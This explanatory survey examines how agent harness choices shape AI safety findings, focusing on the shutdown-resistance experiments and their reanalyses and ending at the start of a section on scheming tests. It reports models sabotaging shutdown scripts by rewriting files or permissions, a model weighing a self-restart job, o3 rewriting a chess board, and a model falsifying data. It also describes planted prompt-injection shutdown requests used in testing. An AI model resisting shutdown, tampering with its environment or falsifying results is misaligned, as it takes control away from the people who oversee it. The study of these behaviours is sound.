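# Pipeline design errors in language-model agent experiments and their effect on safety findings

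## How an agent experiment turns model output into a finding

A language model takes in and produces text. To make one act in a game, in a simulated office or on a real computer, researchers surround it with software that builds its prompts, offers it tools and carries out the actions it chooses. That software is the harness (many papers say "scaffold"), and a model running inside a harness is an agent. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) counts memory, permissions and retries as parts of the harness, but excludes the model's weights and the environment the agent acts on.

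Agent experiments have produced some of the best-known findings in AI safety, including models that sabotaged their own shutdown and models that blackmailed an employee of a fictional company. Readers usually take such findings as evidence about a model's disposition (some papers say "propensity"), which is its tendency to behave in a certain way across a stated range of situations. Disposition differs from capability, which is what a model can do if it tries. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) gives the example of a model that knows how to instruct somebody to develop a bioweapon but refrains from doing so.

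Agent experiments measure a model's dispositions indirectly, through a pipeline of prompts, memory, tools, parsing, environment, scoring and analysis. A choice or mistake at any stage can produce a striking number that is poor evidence about the model. The score depends on the software as well as the model, and *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) points out that people then mistake a change in the experimental setup for a change in the agent.

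### One turn of a resource game

In an invented experiment, four agents, all running on the same model, share an island for 30 rounds. In each round an agent may gather food, share food with a neighbour, or attack a neighbour and take what it has. To test whether scarcity makes agents violent, the researchers run the game with plentiful food and with scarce food and compare how often agents attack. In round 12, an agent named Bo takes its turn.

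The harness first assembles a prompt from the rules, Bo's persona, Bo's current stock of food, the list of actions and an instruction about how to format the answer. These pieces often come from different files and can contradict each other. For example, the rules might let Bo skip a turn while the format instruction requires one of the three actions. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a large comparison of agents, reports a similar conflict. One harness required models to return an answer even when they abstained, and to mark the abstention in a separate field. Models sometimes put their explanation for abstaining in the answer field, which lowered their accuracy.

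The harness must also select memories to include in the prompt, because the model retains nothing between calls. The selection must fit the context window, which is the maximum amount of text a model can take in at one call, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). When the record grows too long, the harness truncates it, usually by removing the oldest part. For example, a neighbour named Cal gave Bo food in round 3 and raided somebody in round 10. If the harness keeps only the last eight rounds, Bo's prompt in round 12 no longer includes the gift and describes Cal only as the agent who raided somebody.

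Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, write this step as

a_t ~ π_θ( · | c(s_t) )

where s_t is the agent's full state at step t, including any stored memory, c is the function with which the harness builds the prompt, π_θ is the model, and a_t is the output that the model samples. The model never receives s_t. It receives c(s_t), so if Bo "forgets" Cal's gift, the forgetting is a property of c.

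The harness then calls the model by sending it the prompt, usually on a provider's servers, with settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the output is. A provider may update a model without announcing it. If that happens halfway through the experiment, the plentiful runs and the scarce runs use different models under the same name. Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *ODD+LLM*, reviewed 28 published simulations with language-model agents and found that none recorded the system fingerprint, which identifies the exact build behind a model's name.

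Suppose the model now writes that attacking Cal would bring in food quickly but that Bo would rather gather. Action parsing turns this text into an action the game can carry out. A crude parser that takes the first action word in the text will record an attack. If the text contained no valid action, the result would be a parse failure, and the harness would try again or substitute a fallback action chosen by the researchers. Each fallback then enters the data as if the model had chosen it. A later section calculates how often this happens.

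Execution can fail even after correct parsing. If Bo decides to share but the transfer times out, Cal's next prompt may report that Bo gave nothing, and Cal may retaliate against a refusal that never happened. Such faults can affect some models more than others. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a test of 79 tasks with ten attempts each. Its keyword search of the failed attempts found signs of an environment fault, such as a timeout or a missing file, in 40% of one model's failures and 13% of another's. A keyword match does not prove that the fault caused the failure, but a gap that wide could easily be mistaken for a difference in skill.

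Counting attacks seems easy, but to decide whether Bo's messages to Cal amount to threats, the researchers will probably use a judge model, a language model that scores another model's behaviour. Its verdicts depend on how they word its instructions. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Xinran Zhang (2026) wrote 12 versions of a judge's instructions, all with the same definition of harm, and had one judge model apply each version to the same answers from six models. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, while GPT-4.1's share varied by only 2.1 percentage points. DeepSeek V3 was rated the least safe of the six under every wording. Zhang had no human labels to compare against, so could not establish which wording was right.

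Finally, the researchers aggregate the results. Ten runs with four agents and 30 rounds give up to 1,200 decisions per condition, but these decisions are not independent, since one attack in round 2 can set off retaliation that lasts the rest of the game. It is safer to count each run as one observation, though ten runs is a small sample. In a simulation by Downes and colleagues, 35% of 20 runs ended in a particular outcome, with a 95% confidence interval of 18% to 57%.

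### Bugs, unreported choices and confounds

A bug is code that does not do what its developers intended. *Position: Evaluation Scores Are Perishable Knowledge Claims* (2026) describes a serious one found during the development of a 3,700-line harness. Two parts of the program interpreted a value differently, so the harness silently recorded every script failure as a success. Unit and integration tests missed the bug, and the output looked normal. The developers found it only by going through the database. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* also reports a major bug in one benchmark's harness, found by analysing logs of the agents' actions, and excludes that harness from its analysis.

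An unreported choice is a reasonable option, correctly coded, that a paper does not disclose even though another reasonable option would have changed the result. Downes and colleagues asked whether an independent programmer could settle each detail of the 28 simulations they reviewed from the paper and its linked materials. For 77% of the details about building prompts and handling outputs, the programmer would have to guess at least in part. The parse-failure rate was missing from 93% of the papers. One person classified the details, so these figures are approximate, and many of the gaps may be harmless. When Downes and colleagues rebuilt one published game and tried six alternative settings for details that its main text left open, the outcome stayed within statistical noise, though the noise was considerable with 20 runs per setting.

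With a confound, the setup works as intended and the paper may describe it perfectly, yet the behaviour has a rival explanation. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, take shutdown as their example. A model that interferes with its own shutdown may have a general tendency towards self-preservation. It may also be a model that people can push into almost any behaviour with a carefully built scenario, in which case self-preservation has nothing special to do with it. (The dispute over one such experiment, where the rival explanation is the order of instructions, comes in the next section.)

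The same symptom can come from any of these sources. Suppose agents on the island attack more under scarcity because the harness has cut early gifts out of their prompts. If the researchers meant to keep the full history and a mistyped constant shortened it, this is a bug, and they need to correct it and rerun the experiment. If they chose to keep only eight rounds and left that out of the paper, it is an unreported choice, and they need runs with other memory limits. If they reported a limit of 2,000 tokens, but hungry agents happen to write longer messages and so lose their history sooner, it is a confound, because the effects of scarcity and forgetting cannot be separated from the attack rate. Only a new control condition with plentiful food and an equally short memory can address that.

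### When a pipeline choice dominates a result

Most pipeline choices have some effect, so the size of the effect matters. A choice dominates a result when changing it alone moves the outcome by at least as much as the difference the study reports between models or conditions. Write Y(k, h) for the outcome in condition k with pipeline h. A study that compares conditions A and B with pipeline h₀ reports the difference

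D = Y(A, h₀) − Y(B, h₀)

and a single change that turns h₀ into h₁ dominates if |Y(k, h₁) − Y(k, h₀)| ≥ |D| for either condition. Suppose Bo and the others attack in 20% of turns when food is scarce and 12% when it is plentiful, so that D is 8 pp. If a new wording of the action list lifts the scarce figure from 20% to 31%, the wording dominates.

Dominance alone does not refute the finding. If the new wording also raises the plentiful figure by 11 pp, to 23%, the gap remains 8 pp even though both percentages have changed. If it raises the plentiful figure to 35%, the conclusion reverses. Distinguishing these outcomes requires measuring both conditions under both wordings.

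Whether the harness affects scores more than the model does depends on which models and harnesses researchers compare. Zhang and colleagues ran three models in three harnesses on 100 programming tasks. Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 percentage points, while changing the model within one harness moved it by 2.5 to 5 points, and the order of two models flipped in six of nine comparisons. But the team had picked models that were close together on a leaderboard and harnesses that ranged from bare to elaborate, which makes a larger harness effect more likely. Three of the six flips also depend on a gap of half a point, which is one solved task in 200 attempts. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports the opposite result from a statistical model fitted across many benchmarks, with a spread between models 5.2 times the spread between harnesses. The two results are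 compatible because small differences between models often disappear or reverse when the harness changes, while large ones tend to remain.

### Why safety studies are exposed

Both comparisons concern capability, where successes are plentiful and a test can usually check them. Safety researchers often look for behaviour that hardly ever occurs. Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no cases of the unsanctioned behaviour they wanted to study in the first versions of their test environments, and they had to modify the environments until some appeared. They believe this is common practice. Modifying environments in this way is a fair method for showing that a safeguard can fail, but an unreliable basis for explaining why it failed.

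Circular analysis can lead a team to the wrong cause of an agent's misbehaviour. Suppose a team writes a scenario in which an agent faces replacement, sees no misbehaviour, and adjusts the details until the agent misbehaves. The team then removes the threat, sees less misbehaviour and concludes that the threat was the cause. But the team kept those details because they produced misbehaviour when the threat was present, partly by luck. Almost any further change would have moved the rate back towards its average, an effect called regression to the mean. Järviniemi and colleagues guarded against this by testing each adjustment on randomly drawn versions of the scenario and on randomly chosen models.

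Running only a few trials can make misbehavior look rarer or more common than it is. An agent that misbehaves in 14% of runs has about a one in twenty chance of showing no misbehavior in 20 runs. People may also repeat a single dramatic transcript widely without knowing how often the behavior occurs. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) revisits the story that GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit and lied to get past a test meant to block bots. A researcher had suggested TaskRabbit, and a researcher did the browsing because the model could not.

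Researchers also have to infer the model's motive. In one study of models playing chess against a strong program, they counted an unexpected move as a possible hack because the model might have been trying to confuse its opponent. Summerfield and colleagues object that it might simply have been a bad move, though they accept the study's finding that OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games. On the island, an attack by Bo could likewise reflect hostility, or obedience to a line in the prompt about surviving at all costs.

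Another difficulty is that a model may recognise an invented scenario as invented. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. Its effect on behaviour is unsettled. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Schoen and colleagues in which reasoning about being in a test lowered the rate of covert actions, and another by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff in which stated awareness had only a limited effect on open-weight models. Developers usually measure awareness by having a judge model search a model's written reasoning for remarks about testing. That method misses unstated awareness, and *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points to evidence that knowledge of evaluations picked up in training can make models act more safely without mentioning testing.

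A single genuine case of blackmail proves that a model is capable of blackmail, and some researchers would argue that a worst case needs only one such example. Summerfield and colleagues grant that such examples can flag a risk, and they do not claim that scheming is impossible. They object to inferring what models tend to do from one occurrence in a scenario built to produce it.

### Disposition and the choice of harness

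A model's disposition can't be observed without a harness, because a model does nothing until somebody sends it text, and whoever does so has already chosen a prompt, some settings and a way of interpreting the reply. This is also true of questionnaires, which describe a situation briefly and ask the model what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young point out that questionnaires assume "scaffold-generalization", meaning that the answers carry over to what the same model does as an agent, with long and messy inputs and real tools. They consider this assumption unsupported so far and treat its truth as an open empirical question.

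*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, first with direct calls and then inside three harnesses. For two of the harnesses, the average score stayed within 2 percentage points of the direct calls. Individual models' scores varied more. In the third harness, on identical questions about sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 percentage points worse than with direct calls and Llama 4 scored 18.8 points better.

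Those benchmarks measure fairly mild behaviour. Gertler and colleagues relay a preliminary OpenAI result on more serious behaviour, from an evaluation OpenAI built after its models broke out of their test environment in July 2026. The models' measured tendency to compromise systems outside the assigned task could fall more than 100-fold when OpenAI replaced its research setup with the harness and system prompt of a released product. Because OpenAI changed the harness and system prompt together, the result doesn't separate their effects, and the figure applies only to that evaluation.

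People always deploy a model inside some harness, so one could object that separating the two is artificial. Zhang and colleagues accept this for deployment. A company about to release a product should test the model in that product's harness, and a frightening result from another harness may not apply to it. A claim about the model itself requires evidence of how far the result holds as the harness changes. If scarcity increases attacks on the island with both long and short memory, under several wordings of the rules, and with a parser that handles hesitant answers, the researchers have evidence of a disposition over that range. If the effect appears only with the eight-round memory, the finding is about agents with eight-round memories, which could still matter to anyone who plans to deploy one.

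## Shutdown resistance and the order of instructions

Anyone who runs an agent needs to be able to stop it partway through a task. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI agents, reported that some models sabotaged the script that would shut them down, even after being told to allow the shutdown. Google DeepMind's interpretability team rebuilt the experiment and eliminated the behaviour by rewriting a few sentences of the prompt. A small replication has since reproduced both results with one model, so the dispute is mostly about how to interpret them.

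### Palisade's experiment

Palisade gave each model a sandbox, an isolated computer on which it could run commands, and a short list of easy maths problems. The model ran a program named next_question to get each problem, and had to submit all its answers at the end. After a few problems, the program printed a warning that the next request would shut the computer down. A model that requested another problem would trigger a shutdown script before it could submit its answers. But the script was an ordinary file in the same sandbox, so a model could rewrite it or change its permissions and carry on with the problems.

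In the first runs, OpenAI's o3, then the company's most capable model, sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 attempts. Palisade then added a sentence telling the models to allow the shutdown. Three OpenAI models, including o3, still sabotaged it in some runs, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in every run.

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) extended the work to thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. The highest sabotage rate despite an explicit instruction not to interfere was 97% (95% confidence interval 96% to 98%). *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), a philosophical critique of arguments that advanced AI would be hard to switch off, reports rates of 88% to 95% for o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 without such an instruction. Most of the other models resisted far less. According to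 Ukranews' *Grok is the most stubborn*, eight of the thirteen prevented shutdown at least once in 1,000 attempts, and six still did so after an instruction to allow it. This count treats a model that interferes once in 1,000 runs the same as one that interferes in nine runs out of ten.

### Google DeepMind's reanalysis

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reconstructed the environment from Palisade's released transcripts because Palisade had not yet shared its code when the work began. It mainly used Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran 1,000 episodes of each variant. The user's message told the model to keep running a program named next_task until it printed "Done", and then submit its answers. The third time the model ran the program, the output contained a problem to solve and a warning that the next call would shut the model down.

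Without advance notice of a shutdown, Gemini 2.5 Pro immediately made that call in 7% of episodes. Otherwise it mostly tried to submit its answers early, save them, or read the program and the shutdown script. The team then changed the user's message to warn that a shutdown might come and that the model must comply, and compliance rose to 84%. In the other 16% of episodes, the model listed files, read the scripts, tried to rename one, or tried to remove the permission that lets the shutdown script run. In its written reasoning for these episodes, the model always explained that it had to find a way to finish the task, or at least to keep the work it had not yet submitted.

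The user had given two conflicting instructions without making clear which took priority. When the team rewrote the message so that shutdown took precedence over every other instruction, Gemini's compliance reached 100%. It stayed at 100% when the message added that the model would be wiped and replaced by a newer one. With the same two messages, neither o3 nor o4-mini tried to avoid shutdown in 500 episodes. The team had developed its wording by watching Gemini, so testing the OpenAI models helped check that it had not just tuned a prompt to one model.

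A control experiment used the original, unclarified instructions but moved the shutdown request to after the model had submitted its answers. All three models complied every time, over 1,000 episodes for Gemini and 500 for each of the others. A model that valued its own survival would have as much reason to resist after the last answer as before it. This control is better evidence against a survival drive than the test with a threat of replacement, because its prompt didn't include the sentence ranking shutdown above everything else, and that sentence might have suppressed such a drive.

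None of this shows that the true rate of resistance is zero. If Gemini resisted in 0.3% of episodes, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no resistance in 1,000 episodes. Google DeepMind doesn't claim that its wording works in general and considers it plausible that resistance would return in a modified environment.

The model's reasoning also showed that it often doubted the situation. A judge model looked for speculation that the shutdown message was part of the challenge, and people checked a sample of its verdicts. The judge found such speculation in 33% of the non-compliant episodes without advance notice and in 89% of those with advance notice, which plainly instructed the model to comply. The percentage rose because the notice reduced non-compliance without speculation from about 620 to 20 per 1,000 episodes, while non-compliance with speculation fell only from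 about 310 to 140. The post gives no matching figure for episodes in which the model complied, so the suspicion may accompany resistance without causing it.

### What counts as resistance

Google DeepMind counted anything other than an immediate call to next_task as non-compliance, including when a model looked at a file before complying or handed in its answers early. Compliance in 7% of episodes therefore does not mean resistance in the other 93%. Palisade, by contrast, counted only successful sabotage as resistance. Its released code checks for a file that appears only if the model has bypassed the shutdown.

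The choice of measure can make the same model look different. When instructed to allow shutdown, Gemini 2.5 Pro never sabotaged the shutdown script in Palisade's early runs, but it failed Google DeepMind's stricter test in 16% of episodes. The environments also differed, so the measure may not explain the whole gap. But a strict count puts saving one's work before shutdown in the same category as disabling the script, and most people would not consider saving work to be resistance.

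Each measure also has a weakness. Palisade's measure does not detect failed attempts to disable the script, which matter to anyone studying motives. The strict measure can penalise a model for misunderstanding the procedure. Google DeepMind noticed that Gemini sometimes made no call at all, which Palisade's measure would have counted as compliance, because it took silence to be the way to accept a shutdown. The clarified message therefore also included an instruction to keep calling next_task. Some of the improvement in the strict score may come from that instruction and not from the new order of priorities.

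### Why Palisade's clearer prompts left some resistance

Soon after its first results, Palisade heard the objection about conflicting instructions. In July 2025 it reported tests of four clearer wordings. The mildest told the model to allow the shutdown even if the task was unfinished. The strongest added that this "should take priority over literally any other instruction". Resistance fell, but OpenAI's codex-mini still prevented shutdown in 47% of runs under one of the milder wordings.

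One reason is that Palisade put the shutdown instruction in the system prompt. An application's developers write this prompt, which comes before anything the user types, and OpenAI trains its models to give developers' instructions priority over users'. Some readers had suggested that models ignored the shutdown instruction because it was only in the user's message. When Palisade moved it to the system prompt, sabotage became more frequent. Schlatter and colleagues confirmed the pattern in the full study and called it surprising. The July tests of clearer wording also included several small changes that had increased resistance. Moving the instruction had the largest effect of these changes, and it worked against the effect of the clearer wording.

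Palisade could not explain the effect of placement. When the instruction to allow shutdown was in the user's message, models often reported that they had ignored it in favour of the developer's instructions. If that were the true cause, moving it into the system prompt should have reduced resistance. But the move changes the instruction's order as well as its rank, since the model then reads it before the user's request. An experiment that varied rank and order separately could show which matters.

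Differences in where the instruction was placed probably explain why published figures for Grok 4 seem to contradict each other. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that the model's resistance rose from 93% to 97% because of stricter wording. Thorstad reports that resistance fell to 72% with an instruction in the user's message, to 67% with a clearer version and to 2% with the strongest version. Stricter wording is unlikely to have had both effects from the same position, so the 97% most likely comes from runs with the instruction in the system prompt.

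By the test in the previous section, the wording dominates the comparison between models. With the plain instruction in the user's message, Grok 4 resisted in 72% of runs and o3 in 2%, a difference of 70 percentage points. Changing only the wording changed Grok 4's resistance rate by the same 70 points. A researcher who had tried only the strongest version of the instruction would have had little reason to single out Grok 4.

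The order of sentences within a prompt may also matter. A comment under *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Palisade's July post, points out that every version of the prompt began with the maths task and then introduced shutdown as an exception. The commenter suggested starting instead with what to do when a shutdown message arrives. Google DeepMind's rewrite did not isolate the effect of order, because it stated outright which instruction took precedence and explained how to comply. The team also tried Palisade's clarified prompts in its own environment and found them less effective than the DeepMind rewrite, so wording accounts for at least part of the difference between the two groups' results.

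Another reader of the July post found smaller sources of confusion. The prompt used "task" for the whole problem set, while next_question reported how many "tasks" were left. Several models also tried to hand in answers one at a time. The reader fixed both problems and described the assignment as a graded exercise. The model earned points for the user's task until a shutdown notice arrived, and after that only for allowing the shutdown. With this prompt, o3 and o4-mini avoided shutdown in none of 100 runs, and codex-mini in one. The result for o3 is the most informative, because the reader had adjusted the wording while testing the other two models.

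BlueDot, which runs courses in AI safety, published a one-week replication from a project sprint in December 2025. It used Palisade's code and measure, one model (o4-mini) and 100 runs per condition. With Palisade's instruction in the system prompt, the model sabotaged shutdown in about 15% of runs, compared with the 23.4% Palisade reported. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide in roughly one replication in twenty. With prompts modelled on Google DeepMind's, the rate was zero. The replication changed the system prompt, the user's message and the framing of the questions together, so it doesn't identify which change eliminated the sabotage. It is evidence, though, that Google DeepMind's result wasn't due only to its home-made environment or its stricter measure.

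Neither Google DeepMind nor BlueDot tested the clarified prompts on Grok 4 or GPT-5. For Grok 4, the most resistant model in Palisade's study, the best available figure is still the 2% under Palisade's strongest wording.

### The argument over motive

Google DeepMind concludes that this environment has too many confounds to provide good evidence of self-preservation. The team thinks it shows a risk of unclear instructions causing accidental harm, and little sign of a model pursuing its own agenda. They do not rule out a mild preference for survival, which the environment is too noisy to measure. Gerson and Aditya agree in *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, though two researchers who worked on the reanalysis advised their project. They suggest, as a rule of thumb, that if clarifying a task's priorities eliminates a behaviour, the behaviour probably came from unclear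 instructions.

A critic in the discussion under Google DeepMind's post rejected that inference. Staying switched on helps with almost any goal, and AI safety researchers call such subgoals instrumentally convergent. On the critic's account, the model recognises that a shutdown would stop it from finishing, takes this as a reason to prevent the shutdown, and gives way only when an explicit instruction outweighs that reason. A clarified prompt would then also produce full compliance, so the 100% compliance rate can't show whether the model was confused or had a motive that a strong enough instruction can override. The critic also doubted that clarifying prompts would scale, because nobody can list every harmful step that might help with a task.

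In reply, one author distinguished between narrow and general forms of this reasoning. In the narrow form, a model resists shutdown because it would prevent the model from completing the task it has been given. In the general form, training has left the model with a tendency to preserve itself whatever it is doing. The author argued that instruction-following and the narrow form explain all the data, so the general form is unnecessary.

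The critic thought the distinction mattered little, because a model that concludes anew in every session that it should avoid being shut down is about as dangerous as one with a permanent drive to do so. The author thought it mattered a great deal. If a model's goals come from its prompt, people can put limits in the prompt too, and a model that reliably follows them is much safer than one with hidden goals from training. The two agree on most of what the models did but disagree on whether limits written in plain language will keep working as models take on longer tasks, which no version of the maths experiment can settle.

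Palisade's explanation is closer to Google DeepMind's than talk of a "survival drive" suggests. In an update quoted by Live Science, Palisade wrote that neither unclear instructions nor survival behaviour could be the whole explanation. It thought the most likely cause was reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards success and may teach some models to put finishing tasks above following instructions carefully. In a December 2025 fundraising post, *Help keep AI under human control*, Palisade wrote that current training seems to produce models that "go hard" at tasks and are harder to interrupt. It also conceded that behavioural research has so far mostly shown that a model can do something under certain conditions, and less about when and why it does.

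Palisade did find some evidence that models may resist shutdown in order to survive. When it told models that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again, resistance rose substantially in every model it tested. Replacing "allow yourself" with "allow the machine" in the shutdown instruction reduced resistance in o3, but not in other models. Palisade warned that the "only copy" prompt was especially unrealistic and that models had probably recognised it as fiction.

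Google DeepMind's threat of replacement had no such effect, but both results can be right, because the threat may matter only when the prompt leaves unclear which instruction takes priority. The reader who had rewritten the prompt as a graded exercise added a line much like Palisade's, and no model avoided shutdown in more than two of 100 runs. Thorstad suggests that the replacement message can also be read as a reason for the shutdown, which makes the request easier to understand. If so, it was a weaker provocation than Google DeepMind intended.

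Thorstad gives four reasons not to treat Palisade's study as evidence that people would be unable to stop a catastrophic AI. The task involved no significant harm, it was the only task, the shutdown resistance was largely confined to Grok 4, and clearer instructions eliminated it in the models that Google DeepMind tested. The point about Grok 4 is the weakest because it relies on the runs with the shutdown instruction in the user's message. When the instruction was in the system prompt, o4-mini also resisted, in 23.4% of Palisade's runs.

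The evidence that these models value their own survival is weak, mainly because they all accepted shutdown once the task was over, but there is stronger evidence of a practical problem. Palisade's instruction to allow the shutdown even with the task unfinished is fairly clear by ordinary standards. One commenter compared it to telling a student before a quiz that if somebody comes to take the pen, the student should let them. Few students would refuse. A member of the Google DeepMind team answered that an escape room is a better comparison, since a player there would take a sudden announcement that the game is about to end as part of the game. The models may well have interpreted the message that way, but that would not help an operator who urgently needs to stop an agent.

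### What each reading predicts

If models resist because they are unsure which instruction takes priority, stating the priority should stop the resistance in any environment, and threats of deletion should make no difference. More careful reasoning should also help. But when Palisade raised the setting that controls how long a model reasons before it acts, most models showed no noticeable change, and o4-mini's sabotage rate more than doubled.

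If models obstruct a shutdown to finish their work, resistance should depend on the state of that work. It should disappear when the task is complete, as it did in Google DeepMind's control, or when somebody cancels the task. It may increase when the model is nearly done. A specific instruction might suppress it in one setting without affecting other kinds of obstruction.

A general drive for self-preservation should appear even when no task is at stake, grow when the model faces permanent deletion, and persist to some degree despite clear instructions. None of Google DeepMind's results fit this pattern, but Palisade's "only copy" result fits part of it. In *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, Kahn (2026) reported on models that tried to prevent the shutdown of *other* models, which the next section discusses.

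Confusion is harder to distinguish from task-driven obstruction, since under either explanation, stating which instruction takes priority should reduce resistance. The critic proposed adding only a general sentence saying that the model's real goal is to obey the user's intent, and predicted that resistance would continue. The author also predicted this, but because the model could not tell what the user intended in such an odd situation. The test therefore could not have distinguished the two explanations. Another commenter suggested giving a model its goal through training instead of through the prompt. Rewording the prompt could then not remove the source of the conflict, and any remaining resistance would be much harder to attribute to unclear instructions.

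### Tests on 2026 models

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest later test. The team cut recorded agent sessions short, inserted a request to stop and recorded how a model responded. The harness let the model stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature showing whether the request came from the authorised operator. The team tested seven models on two programming benchmarks and on recordings of real developers' sessions, using six wordings of the request and ten positions in the session, for 63,000 evaluations in total.

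Models rarely failed to comply. They did so in 3.6% of the tests on Terminal-Bench 2, 1.4% of those built from developers' sessions and 0.8% of those on SWE-bench Verified. The highest rate for any model was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench 2, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3%. Models may have complied more often on the benchmarks because they recognised them as tests, since judge models easily identified the benchmarks as evaluations. But the judges found the developers' sessions about as similar to evaluations as genuine deployment records were.

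Several details are consistent with agents resisting in order to finish their work. In all three datasets, non-compliance was lowest when agents were told that their task had been cancelled. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3% near the start of a session to 1.2% near the end, and 14.4% of non-compliant responses there cited the work being almost complete. When told that it had used 95% of its token budget and must stop, Kimi K3 took this as a reason to hurry and wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". But stated reasons are weak evidence of motive, and the most common one on Terminal-Bench, given in 38.6% of non-compliant responses there and mostly by Qwen, was that the request was suspicious, which is unrelated to the task.

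Suspicion of a shutdown request is sometimes appropriate, because an agent that stops whenever some text tells it to is easy to sabotage. In a prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in a file or web page that the agent will read. Before adding the signature check, Biyani and colleagues had run the same requests as plain text. They had also planted a fake shutdown request in the data for 32 tasks per model, where stopping was the wrong response. The results on Terminal-Bench 2 were as follows.

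| Model | Non-compliance with signature check | Non-compliance without it | Stopped on a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

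Fable 5 appears fully compliant in one setup but resistant in nearly a quarter of cases in the other. It was also among the hardest models to fool with planted shutdown requests, which suggests that its refusals came more from doubt about the sender than from a wish to keep working. Gemini 3.1 Pro appears cooperative in both setups, but it also stopped for most of the planted requests. The runs without the check also used fewer positions per task and left out a reminder about verification, so the check may not explain the whole difference between the setups.

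Even with the check in place, some agents confirmed that a request was genuine and then carried on. In the developers' sessions, 60.8% of non-compliant responses came after a successful verification. Part of this is a scoring problem. In 18.5% of the non-compliant responses in those sessions, the model agreed to stop and asked for no delay, but then selected the action for postponing. The harness recorded these responses as non-compliant, although the model may have picked the wrong option by mistake.

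Biyani and colleagues measured whether a model stops when asked. They blocked the commands it proposed, so no model could tamper with anything, and a model that manipulated its operator into never sending a stop request would have scored as fully compliant. Palisade's original finding was about tampering, for which the newer evidence is thinner. In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a language model controlled a robot dog through a camera and movement commands as it patrolled a room. In 3 of 10 trials on the physical robot and 52 of 100 in simulation, the model saw a person press a button that would shut the robot down and took steps to prevent this, such as editing the relevant code. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown reduced the behaviour in simulation but did not eliminate it.

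Two groups have reported tampering by DeepSeek's models. In October 2026, AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) described a Chinese safety group's tests, in which the company's latest model showed stronger safety controls than earlier versions but could still disable software intended to shut it down. A month later, Concordia AI published *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which DeepSeek commissioned but could not revise. Faisal's *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (2026) reports that in these tests the model rewrote the script in 40% of relevant cases when it ran without added guardrails. This is far above the 8.5% in the table, but that figure is for ignoring a request, in a different environment. To learn why the model rewrote the script, researchers would need to repeat the test once with shutdown given explicit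 priority and once with the shutdown arriving after the task.

IT之家's *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026), a Chinese news report on incidents that OpenAI had disclosed, describes a case from ordinary use. An internal model working as a researcher's assistant learned from a Slack conversation that a system update would shut down its instance. It considered setting up an external job to restart itself, then dropped the idea. Instead it saved handover notes, warned the researcher about the interruption and asked for a missing access key. Once it had the key, it moved itself to the new setup. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, did not consider this misalignment, but said that a model that prepares for shutdowns could make other incidents more serious.

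## Scheming tests, prompt additions and available tools

A model schemes when it covertly pursues a goal that its overseers would reject. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues add that the model must do so knowingly, which excludes mistakes. Open disobedience, such as refusing a task or tampering with a shutdown script in full view of the operator, is not scheming. An experiment can usually establish what an agent did and whether it told anyone, but researchers have to infer its goal.

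Early scheming tests often gave the model a goal. Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* describes a test suite from December 2024 that Apollo later ran in three settings, one of which had a "strong goal nudge" in the prompt. Apollo found it hard to turn the results into real-world recommendations. In 2026, several groups studied how often models scheme without a nudge and which parts of the setup affect that rate.

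### Near-zero baselines

Hopman and colleagues (2026) built four realistic settings in which an agent with an ordinary task could scheme, for example to avoid removal or to acquire resources. They varied the agent's model, system prompt and tools. They also varied its environment, changing the stakes for the agent, the degree of oversight, and how much the agent's work would influence the decision. They ran most configurations 100 times and counted the runs in which the agent covertly took the misaligned action.

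Scheming rates were near zero when nothing was added to the prompt and every incentive was at its highest level. The one exception was Gemini 3 Pro, which falsified data in 3 of 100 runs of a budget task. The agent had to summarise a spreadsheet of options for a user, and the cheapest option was to delete the agent.

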